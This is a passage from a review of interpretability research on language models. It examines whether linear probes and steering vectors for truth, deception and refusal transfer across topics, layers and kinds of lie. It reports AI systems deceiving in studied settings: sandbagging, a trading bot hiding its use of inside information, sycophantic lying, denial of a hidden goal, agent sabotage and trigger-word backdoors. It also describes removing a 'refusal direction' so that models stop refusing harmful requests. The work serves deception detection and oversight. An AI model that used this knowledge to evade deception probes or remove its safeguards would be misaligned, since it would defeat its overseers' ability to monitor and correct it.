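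### One vector to read and one to write

Requiring a single vector to both detect a concept and change behaviour would have rejected useful directions at both ends of Sadeghi and Becker's path: LLaMA's best truthfulness probe, which steers weakly, and Gemma's Δμ, which detects badly. A general truth direction that steers poorly may still be a good filter. A pair of vectors, one for detecting the concept and one for steering with it, may be a better candidate for the model's concept.

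Researchers can more easily fool themselves with a pair of vectors, one that detects a concept and one that changes behaviour, because a pair is easier to find than a single vector that does both. Someone could match a probe that detects instructions to lie with an unrelated vector that makes the model less accurate, and call the pair "deception". Computing both vectors from the same examples, or one from the other with Haufe and colleagues' formula, rules out such a mismatch. It doesn't guarantee that the second vector will change behaviour as intended, as Galeone and colleagues' results with invented places show, so each vector still has to be tested separately. Another option is to restrict the probe to a subspace already known to affect behaviour.

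It would also help to check that the reading and writing vectors represent the same concept. One test would be to fit a second probe on ordinary lies at a later layer, then see whether adding the writing vector at the earlier layer changes this probe's score as those lies do. This would be more informative than checking the reading vector's score at the same layer, which must rise whenever the angle between the two vectors is below 90 degrees.

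Separating the vectors also changes how we should interpret a probe's failure to transfer. Suppose that in a new context for the first example, formality pushes the two coordinates in opposite directions, so their covariance is −0.8. The mean difference for deception is still Δμ = (1, 0), but the old probe's AUROC falls from 0.88 to 0.66 because its correction for formality now adds noise instead of removing it. Refitting the probe gives (1, 0.8), which has a cosine of only 0.22 with the old one. Someone who compared only the probes would conclude that the model represents deception differently in the new context, when only the noise has changed.

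## Does a truth direction hold across topics, tasks and layers?

Researchers have argued for years about failed transfer in the case of truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt a lie detector proposed by Azaria and Mitchell. The detector was a small neural network, not a linear probe, and it used a language model's activations near the end of a statement to predict whether the statement was true. The training data were plain statements, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", on topics including animals, companies and inventions.

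On Meta's LLaMA 30B, detectors fitted on other topics classified 81–83% of statements about science correctly, depending on the layer. When Levinstein and Herrmann negated some of these statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy on the negated versions fell to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. They then added the original science statements and negated statements about companies to the training data, so the detectors had seen both the facts and examples of negation. Accuracy on the negated science statements rose only to 53–60%.

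### What the early probes picked up

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the detectors had probably learned a property that merely accompanies truth in plain statements, such as "true and contains no negation" or "true and commonly believed". Better training data can rule out some of these candidates, but they doubt it can rule out all. Researchers can only train on statements they can label with confidence, and such statements tend to be easy to verify and widely believed.

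A method that needs no labels had similar trouble. It trains a probe to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, as probabilities of truth should. In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, the probes usually just learned which sentences contained a negation, and their accuracy was 50–57%.

A detector of "true and contains no negation" would call every negated statement false and be right about half the time, so it doesn't explain an accuracy of 37%. *Truth is Universal*, a later study of the same failure, offers a better explanation, in which activations carry truth along two directions. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then roughly

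τg + τpq

where g and q are vectors, which we can take to be perpendicular. Along g, true statements always lie on the same side. Along q, true and false statements swap sides when there is a negation. For plain statements the formula gives τ(g + q), so a probe fitted on them points along g + q. On negated statements, that probe's score is τ(|g|² − |q|²). If q is longer than g, true statements score lower than false ones and the probe is upside down. Fitting on equal numbers of plain and negated statements cancels q and leaves g. The classifier proposed in *Truth is Universal* reached 94% accuracy on simple statements.

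### A weak model or an early layer?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, blame the language model when a truth probe fails to generalize. In eight Llama models, they fitted probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the stronger models, linear probes did about as well as small neural networks, so the choice of probe seems to matter less than the choice of model.

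Whether a truth direction holds also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes separated true affirmative statements from false ones almost perfectly. But from layer 4 to layer 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so they ranked nearly every false negated statement above nearly every true one. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

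The relative sizes of g and q account for this. At layer 7, q explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and g about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in later layers g explained more than q. The two-direction picture therefore describes a stage of processing before the model has fully combined the fact with the "not".

If g and q are equally long, the formula implies that a probe fitted on plain statements will perform at chance on negated ones. Bao and colleagues tested the 8B models at layers 12 and 13, so their probes might have worked a few layers later on the two topics where they failed. Because they compared models at one layer each, it is hard to tell whether a model lacks a consistent truth direction or forms it later.

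### Harder tasks and other prompts

Truth probes transferred fairly well to new sentence forms. Bao and colleagues fitted probes on single statements in Llama-3.1-8B, and these also worked on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", and on answers to exam and trivia questions. On the exam questions, they had a higher AUROC than probes fitted on exam questions. Keeping only the trivia answers that a probe judged true raised accuracy from 55% to 64%. This kept 80% of the answers, and only about a fifth of the discarded ones were right.

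Poulis and colleagues found that a truth direction transferred poorly to statements that required the model to count. They fitted a probe on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country, which a model can check without really counting. The probe's AUROC was only 0.57 on similar statements about five cities, although a probe fitted on the five-city statements reached 0.82. The truth of the five-city statements was therefore partly readable, but mostly not along the direction found with two cities.

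Failures on arithmetic are harder to interpret. Probes for equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three, but under one prompt even a probe fitted on three-operation equations reached only 0.59. The model may not have worked out the answers, which would leave the probes nothing to detect. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the model could do the arithmetic.

They also found that putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact made the fitted probe almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statement. Other wordings of the question gave probes close to each other. Adding the question also helped some probes transfer. A probe for one-operation arithmetic had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts without the question and 1.0 with it.

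A long conversation can reverse a truth direction for some questions but not others. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) replayed prewritten conversations, including one about consciousness, to a Gemma model. Factual and non-factual answers to questions specific to the conversation swapped sides along the model's factuality direction, while answers to generic factual questions stayed roughly where they had been.

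Some reversals happen because the training data never separated truth from something else. In one test in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, the prompt asked for the answer to a sum to be written in square brackets, but the correct answer was in round brackets and a wrong one was in square brackets. A probe fitted on plain and negated facts had an AUROC of 0.070, so it almost always ranked the wrong answer above the correct one. A new probe, trained with added examples in which the system prompt demanded false answers, scored 1.000. This isn't surprising, since the added examples separated truth from obedience. More impressively, the new probe scored at least 0.900 in three models on answers given in roles such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

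*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game to test this ambiguity. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true answer and the required answer always match for an ally and always differ for a rival, so a probe fitted only on ally cases could be reading either. In a Gemma-2-9B model trained to play the game, that probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival cases, while one fitted on both kinds of case had 1.000. The second result shows that the bit was still readable, although the first alone might suggest that the model had hidden or lost the truth. It shows only that, because the second probe had about twice as much training data and the prompt stated the bit outright.

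### The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tries to reconcile the successes with the failures by proposing that a model has truth directions at many levels of generality, from some that work in every domain to some that work in only one.

Ying and colleagues collected statements of five kinds: true by definition, true of the world, true by logic, true in fiction (Frodo carried the ring to Mordor) and ethically right. They added two kinds of lie. In sycophantic lying, the model answers a science question, then a user who claims expertise and prefers a different answer asks it again. The model counts as lying if it switches to the user's answer. In "expectation-inverted" lying, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement violates the user's expectation and counts as the lie. They also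 used three existing deception benchmarks.

In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the domain it was fitted on. Probes for any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, but they scored only about 0.55 on the two new kinds of lie. A probe fitted on the expectation-inverted statements scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth.

A probe for literal truth should misclassify true statements in the expectation-inverted set, because they have the label that false statements have elsewhere. That last failure therefore isn't really evidence against truth directions. The failure on sycophancy is more troubling, because there the model changes its earlier answer.

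A single probe fitted on all the domains did about as well on each as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists even though most of their probes had missed it. They are right that poor transfer between two domains doesn't rule one out, but the joint probe's success is limited evidence for one, because a joint probe can succeed without a shared direction. Suppose truth moves activations only along e₁ in one domain and only along a perpendicular direction e₂ in another. A probe along e₁ + e₂ separates true from false in both, although the two domains share no truth direction. A better test would be to leave one domain out of the fitting and see whether the probe works there. The five kinds of truth pass a stricter version of this test, since a probe fitted on one works on the rest, but sycophancy doesn't pass it.

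#### Comparing the probes

Ying and colleagues also looked for a measure of similarity between probes that predicts transfer. For probes with weights w_A and w_B, they used

(w_A·Σw_B) / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It can differ enormously from the ordinary cosine. Suppose the activations have variance 1 in one coordinate and 0.0001 in another, and the coordinates are uncorrelated. The probes (1, 10) and (1, −10) point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.98, but their scores have a correlation of 0.98. The second coordinate varies so little that the large weights on it hardly matter.

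Across pairs of domains, this correlation accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A close relationship is expected, because probes whose scores rise and fall together rank statements in much the same order. Still, the result is a reason for caution about using vector stability to judge whether a probe transfers. The probes for definitional and empirical truth had an ordinary cosine near 0, yet the definitional probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on the empirical statements.

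#### Separating general from specific

Like Boxo and colleagues, Ying and colleagues repeatedly fitted probes and removed their directions, but they did so in stages to separate directions by how general they were. They first fitted probes on all domains together, which gave five perpendicular directions that were each fairly accurate in every domain. The first direction classified 85% to 100% of examples correctly, depending on the domain. They then removed directions shared by only some domains, and finally fitted probes on one domain at a time. Most of these single-domain probes were accurate in their own domain and near chance elsewhere.

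These directions are domain-specific partly by design, because the procedure had already removed most of what the domains shared. But they still work in their own domains, which is informative because the procedure might have left no readable information about truth.

In a second experiment, Ying and colleagues removed everything a linear probe could use to detect one kind of truth. Probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly in their own domains, but some no longer transferred to each other's domains. When they fitted a model of overlapping directions to these results, it gave most weight to directions shared by three to six domains. Truth in this language model seems better described by several directions, each shared by some domains, than by one universal direction with local variations.

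Post-training, which turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, appears to make truth probes less able to detect sycophantic lies. Probes for factual and other plain truths had an AUROC of 0.74 on these lies in the base versions of both the 70B and 8B Llama models, but 0.62 (70B) and 0.59 (8B) in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that this drop might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they didn't test whether it causes sycophancy. In the Qwen models, they saw the drop only when they penalised large probe weights more heavily.

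### Why did the general direction steer badly?

Ying and colleagues tested how the directions affected Llama-8B on 1,024 factual questions. They paired each right answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how steering changed the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. The 14 specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, mostly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction lowered it by 0.07 because it made both answers more likely, but the wrong one more so.

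These effects are small. A rise of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by 1.05, and a fall of 0.07 multiplies them by 0.93. Steering had the most effect where the model was already confident of the right answer, and almost none where it had preferred the wrong one.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the model's output. But the general direction can't be a combination of the specific directions in their experiment, because they fitted those after removing the general direction. Each is therefore perpendicular to it, and a vector can't be a combination of vectors that are all perpendicular to it. The general direction might instead be a combination of the domain directions fitted before that removal, but they didn't steer with those.

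The negative effect of the general direction is also a problem. If the direction were an equal mixture of 14 perpendicular directions of equal length, a push along it would move the activation 1/√14, or 27%, as far along each. Those directions have an average effect of 0.05, so if their effects added up, the total would be 14 × 0.27 × 0.05 = 0.19, but the measured effect was −0.07. To produce a negative effect, the mixture would have to lean heavily towards a few harmful directions.

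Steering along the sycophancy direction did more damage than steering along the general one, so at least one direction was harmful. Ying and colleagues therefore also suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, and that directions fitted on facts work better for factual questions. This explains the sign of the effect better than the first explanation does. If so, a general direction fitted without the sycophancy data should no longer do harm, which would be easy to check.

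#### Other explanations

Narrow directions often detect well and steer badly too, so generality may not be the cause. Galeone and colleagues' direction for invented places did both within a single kind of question. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 3 million parameters on number puzzles in which it explores moves and backtracks from dead ends. By the end of an attempt, probes predicted with an AUROC of about 0.94 whether the final answer would be right. The directions also stayed fairly similar from one step to the next in the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens. But steering with them didn't help reliably. In one of the best results on 256 puzzles, a vector optimised to make correct answers more likely corrected five wrong answers and spoiled three right ones. The directions may carry information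 about whether an attempt is going well, but not about what the model should do instead.

A second possibility is that a direction that tracks truth in both honest and dishonest contexts can't also track what the model is about to say. Jayabahu steered a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to lie to rivals. On trials where the secret bit was 1, steering along the probe direction that worked for both allies and rivals moved the share of truthful answers to rivals only between 37% and 52%. Steering along the direction fitted on allies alone, which classified true and false in reverse for rivals, moved it between 16% and 93%. The allies-only direction may have been closer to the answer itself. Jayabahu notes that steering might favour one answer regardless of the truth. Still, if a model uses the truth to choose its lie, changing its truth representation should have opposite effects when it is lying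 and when it is honest.

Ying and colleagues also steered with probe weights rather than differences in means. Their general probe had to correct for noise from many domains, which may have tilted it further from the difference in means than the domain-specific probes. That could explain a weak effect, but it less easily explains a harmful one, because a probe that separates the classes still has a positive component along their difference in means.

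Finally, they report no comparison with random directions, so the shifts of 0.05 and 0.07 have no baseline. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) included this control when it steered Qwen2-7B-Instruct with a direction for correct answers. Random directions changed the error rate on 617 held-out questions by 0.8 percentage points, and perpendicular ones changed it by 0.3. The paper contrasts these changes with the effect of the fitted direction.

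#### A fairly general direction that steers

One result suggests that general directions can steer a model. Marks and Tegmark computed a difference-in-means direction from both plain and negated statements about cities, a mixture that should cancel the part of the truth signal that reverses under negation. *MURANO* (2026), which presents software for such experiments, repeated their test on LLaMA-2-13B, in which the model labels statements as true or false. Adding the direction to the activations on false statements closed 88% of the gap between the model's average scores for false and true statements, and subtracting it on true statements closed 98%. Marks and Tegmark had reported 85% and 97%.

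This direction holds across negation, but its training data covered only one topic, so it is much less general than a direction for all of Ying and colleagues' domains. Labelling a statement as true is also closer to what the direction detects than choosing between two names. Both differences could explain why it steered so much better.

Stability and causal effect don't reliably identify the same truth direction. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, steering with the direction that detected truth across all domains did slight harm, while steering with directions that failed outside their own domain helped slightly. But Marks and Tegmark found a direction with a fair amount of both properties, so the evidence doesn't support a general trade-off.

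Ying and colleagues' experiment also couldn't show the main advantage a general direction would have, because they tested every direction only on factual questions, where a direction for facts should do well. A general direction might help less than the best specific one in each domain but be the only one that helps in all of them. A fairer comparison would also steer with each direction on logic, fiction, ethics and sycophancy, using differences in means as well as probe weights.

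## Do deception probes recognise new kinds of deception?

To fit a deception probe, researchers need examples of a model deceiving someone. These are harder to collect than true and false statements, because developers train chat models to be honest. Researchers usually set up a situation in which the model will lie, fit a probe there, and test it on other kinds of situations.

Much of this work starts from the datasets that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) used in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Yoo and Skapars describe four of them. In the role-play set, the model plays a character in a simple scenario where it can lie. Two sets concern a simulated trader with inside information. In the first, the trader can admit or hide that it used the information. In the second, it has already hidden this, and someone asks it to confirm that it didn't use any. In the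 sandbagging set, the model has instructions to underperform on some tasks and behave normally on others.

Another language model, GPT-4o, labelled each answer honest, deceptive or ambiguous. Yoo and Skapars dropped the ambiguous answers, 38% of the total. This makes every test easier than real monitoring, which includes ambiguous cases. It also left only 59 honest role-play answers for training, compared with 172 deceptive ones.

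Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their best-known probe on pairs of instructions to be honest or dishonest, and it scored above 0.96 on datasets such as insider trading and sandbagging. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B, where the probe scored 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374 on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie about things they know. Probes trained directly on the test sets scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations therefore did separate honest from deceptive examples, but mostly not along the direction learned from the instructions.

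### From role-play to insider trading and sandbagging

Yoo and Skapars looked for the part of a probe that transfers. A probe they fitted on the role-play answers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.874 when the trader had to confirm its earlier story, 0.706 on the trading reports and 0.606 on sandbagging.

They then split the role-play activations into principal components. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of most remaining variation perpendicular to all earlier ones. Probes that used only the top 100 components and were trained on each test set's own labels reached 0.869 to 0.950, so those components held the information the role-play probe had missed.

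A search for a better subset then started with no components and repeatedly added whichever one most improved the AUROC on the test set, while the weights still came from role-play. On average it stopped at 8 components for the confirmations, 14 for sandbagging and 15 for the reports. The AUROC rose to 0.929 on the reports and 0.832 on sandbagging, nearly matching probes trained on those sets. Choosing the components with the most variance did much worse on both. The components that the role-play probe weighted most heavily transferred about as well as the full probe, which suggests that the full probe relied on features specific to role-play.

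The search needs labelled examples of the new kind of deception, which someone facing an unknown kind wouldn't have. Its success is also limited evidence of a shared concept, because the search could succeed even if the role-play weights had nothing to do with sandbagging. About half of the 100 components would still push the score the right way by chance, and the search could keep those and drop the rest. Yoo and Skapars scored the chosen components on held-out examples, which guards against fitting individual answers but doesn't rule out this kind of selection. A better control would shuffle the role-play labels, refit the weights and repeat the search. If it still found a subset that worked well, we could infer little from the original result about what role-play and sandbagging share.

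The chosen subsets give another reason to doubt that there is a shared signal. When Yoo and Skapars ran the search on each full test set, the subsets for the two trading sets had no component in common. This doesn't rule out a shared signal, because different subsets might work equally well.

A second method used no test data. GPT-5-mini read the role-play answers with the highest and lowest values on each component, described the contrast, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful that contrast would be for detecting other deception. No component got more than 6, and 19 got a 6 in both rounds. A probe restricted to those 19 scored 0.881 on the trading reports, closing 78% of the gap between the original probe and the search. On sandbagging it scored 0.662, closing 25%. Scores on the confirmations left too little room for improvement to compare the methods.

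Several of the highly rated components contrast denying something with admitting it or giving details. A trader that hides its inside information usually has to deny something, whereas a sandbagging model just gets answers wrong. A probe for denials would therefore help much more with the reports than with sandbagging, which matches the results. Yoo and Skapars didn't test this explanation or ablate any component to see whether the model's behaviour depends on it.

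### Lying on instruction and lying under pressure

In Luikham's comparison of instructed and spontaneous deception, probes that only separated honest from deceptive answers transferred well, though better from spontaneous to instructed deception than the other way. The difference was larger for probes that also classified the type of lie. A probe fitted on instructed answers recognised only 16.4% of spontaneous fabrications and 39.3% of spontaneous omissions, although it classified 99.5% of honest answers correctly. A probe fitted on spontaneous answers recognised all the instructed fabrications and 92% of the instructed omissions. The probe fitted on instructed answers may still have given many spontaneous lies higher deception scores than honest answers, because correct classification also depends on where the boundaries between classes are set.

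The labels may explain part of the asymmetry. In the instructed setting, an answer counted as deceptive if the prompt had asked for deception, so the probe could learn to detect the request, which the spontaneous prompts didn't contain. Luikham also suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can find them easily detects more obvious lies.

Steering transferred in both directions between instructed and spontaneous deception. For fabrication, the instructed vector had a much larger effect on spontaneous prompts than the spontaneous vector had on instructed ones. For omission, the effects were more even. On spontaneous prompts, subtracting the instructed vector lowered the judged omission score from 49.7 out of 100 to 17.4, and subtracting the spontaneous vector lowered it to 14.0. On prompts that asked for honesty, adding either vector raised the score from 1.1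 to just over 80. The instructed vector was clearly better only at suppressing instructed omission, where it cut the score from 80.2 to 14.3, while the spontaneous vector cut it to 40.2.

The best steering vectors came from the last token of the prompt. There, the cosine between the instructed and spontaneous vectors was only 0.052 for fabrication and 0.008 for omission, far lower than on the answer tokens. Luikham reports these cosines for layer 35 but steered at layers 19 to 32, where the vectors may have been more similar. If they weren't, the steering effect transferred even though the two vectors were nearly perpendicular.

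The control with random directions covered only spontaneous fabrications, and the percentages that turned honest are consistent with a sample of just 29 answers. Some answers might have turned honest without steering, because Luikham selected scenarios in which the model had fabricated once, and it might not do so every time. This would raise the percentages for random directions equally, so the comparison is still fair. The grading was also imperfect. A person who rated 120 answers agreed with the grading model on 85% of judgements about fabrication and 82% about omission, and the grading model sometimes treated a brief but adequate answer as an omission.

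### When a lie and an honest answer use the same words

Lies often differ from honest answers in wording, so a probe can score well by detecting the wording. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, tested for this with Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that language models produced. In its hardest set, the model says whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question. Saying no is a lie if earlier tests showed that it does know. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, 125 of the 139 lies deny knowledge, while most honest answers do not. Checking only whether an answer denies knowledge therefore gives an AUROC of 0.916, without using activations.

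Al Zami and colleagues had the model play 12 deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor and an amnesiac witness, and 13 honest ones, and took the difference between the mean activations for the two sets. This "persona direction" averaged 0.899 over five kinds of lie in Llama, compared with 0.778 for a probe trained on instruction pairs at the same layer. It also transferred better than probes trained on a single kind of lie in three of the four models, but worse in Qwen2.5-72B.

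They then kept only the answers that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest. The persona direction scored 0.721, which is within the range of chance, because 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.733. Random directions can presumably score this high because the lies and the honest answers responded to different questions, and many directions pick up some difference between the questions.

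A direction built to track knowledge did better. Al Zami and colleagues wrote the same denial after 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and took the difference in means between the two sets. On the identical answers, this direction scored 0.793 in Llama and 0.840 in Mistral, both clearly above the random range. Its score was barely above that range in Qwen and inside it in Gemma, where there were only 34 lies. The result is consistent with the direction tracking what the model knows, but it could also reflect the kind of question, since the unanswerable ones were about private details that nobody had recorded.

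Although the persona direction can't distinguish a false "I do not know" from a sincere one, adding it can make Llama more evasive. In 27 role-play scenarios, the prompt gave Llama an unfavourable fact and a reason to hide it. Adding the direction lowered the rate of disclosure from 0.48 to 0.20, while two random directions had no such effect. The steered answers took on the manner of the deceptive roles, so the direction may work by making Llama speak like those roles.

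Wording may also explain a failure on the same kind of lie that Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) report in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. Their logistic probes for Mistral scored 0.14 at an early layer and 0.13 at a later one, so the probes ranked most honest answers above most lies. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents a false denial as the reverse of a plain fabrication. But a probe that gives denials slightly lower scores will also do much worse than chance if most lies in the set are denials and most honest answers aren't.

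The layer can matter as well. In Llama, Al Zami and colleagues found that an instruction-pair probe scored 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. But the layer-40 probe flagged none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers.

### Does more varied training help?

Moustafa and colleagues trained probes with added examples of fabrication, omission, exaggeration or a mixture of all three. The mixture was never best, although training on several kinds of lie should help if probes learn the peculiarities of one dataset. The best choice depended on the test and the layer. At the early layer, exaggeration worked best for detecting lies about being human or an AI, and omission worked best for detecting false denials of knowledge. The researchers added only 1,000 examples and ran no significance tests, so small differences between the conditions may be noise.

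*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* trained probes on 23 different pairs of instructions, most of them aimed at one type of deception, such as concealment or bluffing. The probe with the best average on a validation sample scored 0.721 over ten test sets, compared with 0.689 for the standard instructions. Choosing the best of the 23 separately for each test set raised the score to 0.797, but choosing after seeing the results exaggerates the benefit, because one of 23 probes will often do well by luck. Some of the matches do make sense, though. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the score on MASK, a set of scenarios that pressure the model to lie, from 0.374 to 0.697.

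The strongest evidence that variety helps comes from *Telling FIBS*, which trained probes on up to about 153,000 transcripts from 28 families of examples. Detection of hidden sabotage by AI agents was still improving at the full training set size, and the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987. In another test, two fine-tuned models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, which was true for one and a lie for the other. A probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995, so it can't have relied on the visible words.

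The way researchers question the model helps these probes, though. After each action by an agent, they insert a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and the answer "No". An agent that has sabotaged a task then also denies it falsely, and about three-quarters of the training transcripts also end with an answer to such a question. The probes may therefore succeed more because the questions turn many kinds of misbehaviour into one kind of lie than because the model represents them alike.

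A simpler method detected hidden goals about as well as the probe did. Comparing the model's own probabilities of admitting and denying gave a median AUROC of 0.913 over eight models, against 0.908 for the probe. The probe was a small neural network reading several layers and tokens, so we can learn little from its results about whether a single direction would be enough. For sabotage, however, averages of linear probes from several layers scored within 0.05 of the more complex probes on all but one of the larger models.

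### What counts as deception?

Treating a low transfer score as a probe's failure assumes that the labels in both datasets mean the same thing. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that they often don't. A model may say something false, play a character who lies, or try to make someone believe something false, and each can happen without the others.

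One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a false assurance, but surrounded it with descriptions of the agent's posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. MASK counts this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone. When they told it to stop role-playing, it nearly always identified itself as Gemini again. The insider trading test is similarly ambiguous, because its prompt makes the model a trading bot called Alpha. A probe that transfers from role-play to insider trading could therefore be transferring from one piece of fiction to another.

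A prompt can also change what the model takes to be true. When the system prompt stated that Gemini was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini was very hard to persuade otherwise. Smith and colleagues think the prompt changed its belief, in which case "I am Qwen" is an honest mistake. They also distinguish strategic deception from reflexive responses. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice has probably learned to respond to the name and may not be trying to influence what Alice believes.

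Researchers can avoid the question of intent by looking for statements the model believes to be false, but they still have to decide whose belief counts. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* treats what the model says as a default assistant as its belief, so a flat-earther character lies whenever it says the Earth is flat. A case in *Telling FIBS* suggests a different standard. The paper's researchers trained a model to promote a fictional cloud provider to business customers only, and to deny this goal. The probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to business customers but only 2% of its denials to customers on the free tier. On one reading, the character the model plays for free customers doesn't have the goal, so its denial is sincere.

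Mislabelled examples can give a perfect probe a mediocre score. Suppose a test set has 100 honest answers and 100 labelled deceptive, but in 60 of those labelled deceptive the model was only playing a role. A probe that detected intent perfectly would rank the other 40 above every honest answer and give the 60 the same scores as honest answers. Its AUROC would be 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70, about what the role-play probe scored on the trading reports. A new probe trained on that set's labels could still score very well by learning to detect role-playing as well as intent. A high score for a probe trained on the target therefore shows that a probe can detect whatever the labels mark, but not that the labels mark deception.

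### How to tell the explanations apart

When a probe trained on role-play fails to detect sandbagging, the probe may have learned the wrong feature, the model may represent the two kinds of deception differently, or the labels may mark different things. A useful first experiment would separately vary whether the answer is true, whether the prompt gives the model a fictional role, and whether it tells the model to lie, since these usually vary together. It would use facts that the model states consistently when it has no reason to lie, and follow each prompt with a true answer in one case and a false answer in another.

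*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested two probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues with different prompts for true and false answers, and with the same prompt for both. The role-play probe scored 0.941 when the false answers followed a prompt to play a character, such as an astrologer, and the true ones followed an ordinary assistant prompt. It scored 0.819 when both followed the character prompt. The instruction-pair probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438, so much of its earlier success came from something other than whether the answer was true.

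Tests of deception probes also need to control for honest mistakes. *Rift* compared a small model trained to give wrong answers only after a trigger word with one trained to give the same wrong answers all the time. The first model's activations were harder to summarise with a few directions, which the paper attributes to a conflict between the lie and the model's knowledge. But only the first model's prompts contained the trigger word, and the second model may have retained some of the right answers from its original training. A cleaner test would include the trigger in both models' prompts and check which right answers each model has retained.

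To test whether a model intends to deceive, researchers have to let it produce its own answers, since it didn't choose the ones they wrote, and vary what the listener knows. If the model lies to a listener who could be fooled but not to one who has already seen the evidence, it is more likely to be lying in order to mislead. Researchers could then put answers that pass this test in a separate class from fiction and trained reflexes.

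With the labels settled, researchers could train on every kind of deception but one, balancing the data so that neither the prompt nor the wording predicts the label, and test on the kind they left out. They could then find the signal for role-play lies, remove it while the model answers, and see whether sandbagging changes. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation for the failure | Sorting the answers again by belief, role and intent | Training on the other kinds | Removing the role-play signal |
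|---|---|---|---|
| The probe learned the wrong feature | Its scores follow the role, instruction or wording | Detects the new kind | Both kinds of deception change, if the new signal is shared and causal |
| The model represents the two kinds differently | Its scores follow role-play lies but not sandbagging | Fails on the new kind | Only role-play lies change |
| The labels mark different things | Transfer improves once both sets use the same definition | Depends on which definition the labels use | Hard to interpret until the labels are corrected |

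A probe trained on several kinds of deception can also fail on a new kind because the training examples all share a misleading feature that nobody balanced. Jayabahu shows that this can happen even in a simple game. Two probes for a secret bit both classified new cases perfectly when the model was supposed to tell the truth. When it was supposed to lie, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986 on the same cases. Researchers should therefore try more than one probe that fits the training data equally well before concluding from a failed transfer that a model has several concepts of deception.

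Even a fair test might find no signal common to different kinds of deception. Smith and colleagues expect simple, reflexive kinds to have their own mechanisms. If they are right, a probe for strategic deception should fail on the model trained to mislead Alice, and training the probe to succeed there would make it worse at detecting strategic deception.

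## Is there a single refusal direction?

For refusal, the causal evidence came first, whereas researchers studying truth and deception usually began with a probe and asked later whether its direction affected behaviour. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they computed the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions at many layers and token positions, then chose one of the resulting directions for its effect on refusal and its lack of other effects. Removing that direction made the models far less likely to refuse harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, and one model declined to give the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

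Arditi and colleagues chose a single candidate per model, so their search couldn't show how many other directions would also have changed refusal. They also say that they named the "refusal direction" for its function and that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead, and the answer about yoga is consistent with any of these.

### Cones and independence

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used an optimiser to look for other directions with two properties. Adding more of the direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to stop refusals without changing the answers to harmless requests. They found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone starts from perpendicular unit vectors b₁ to b_N and contains every combination

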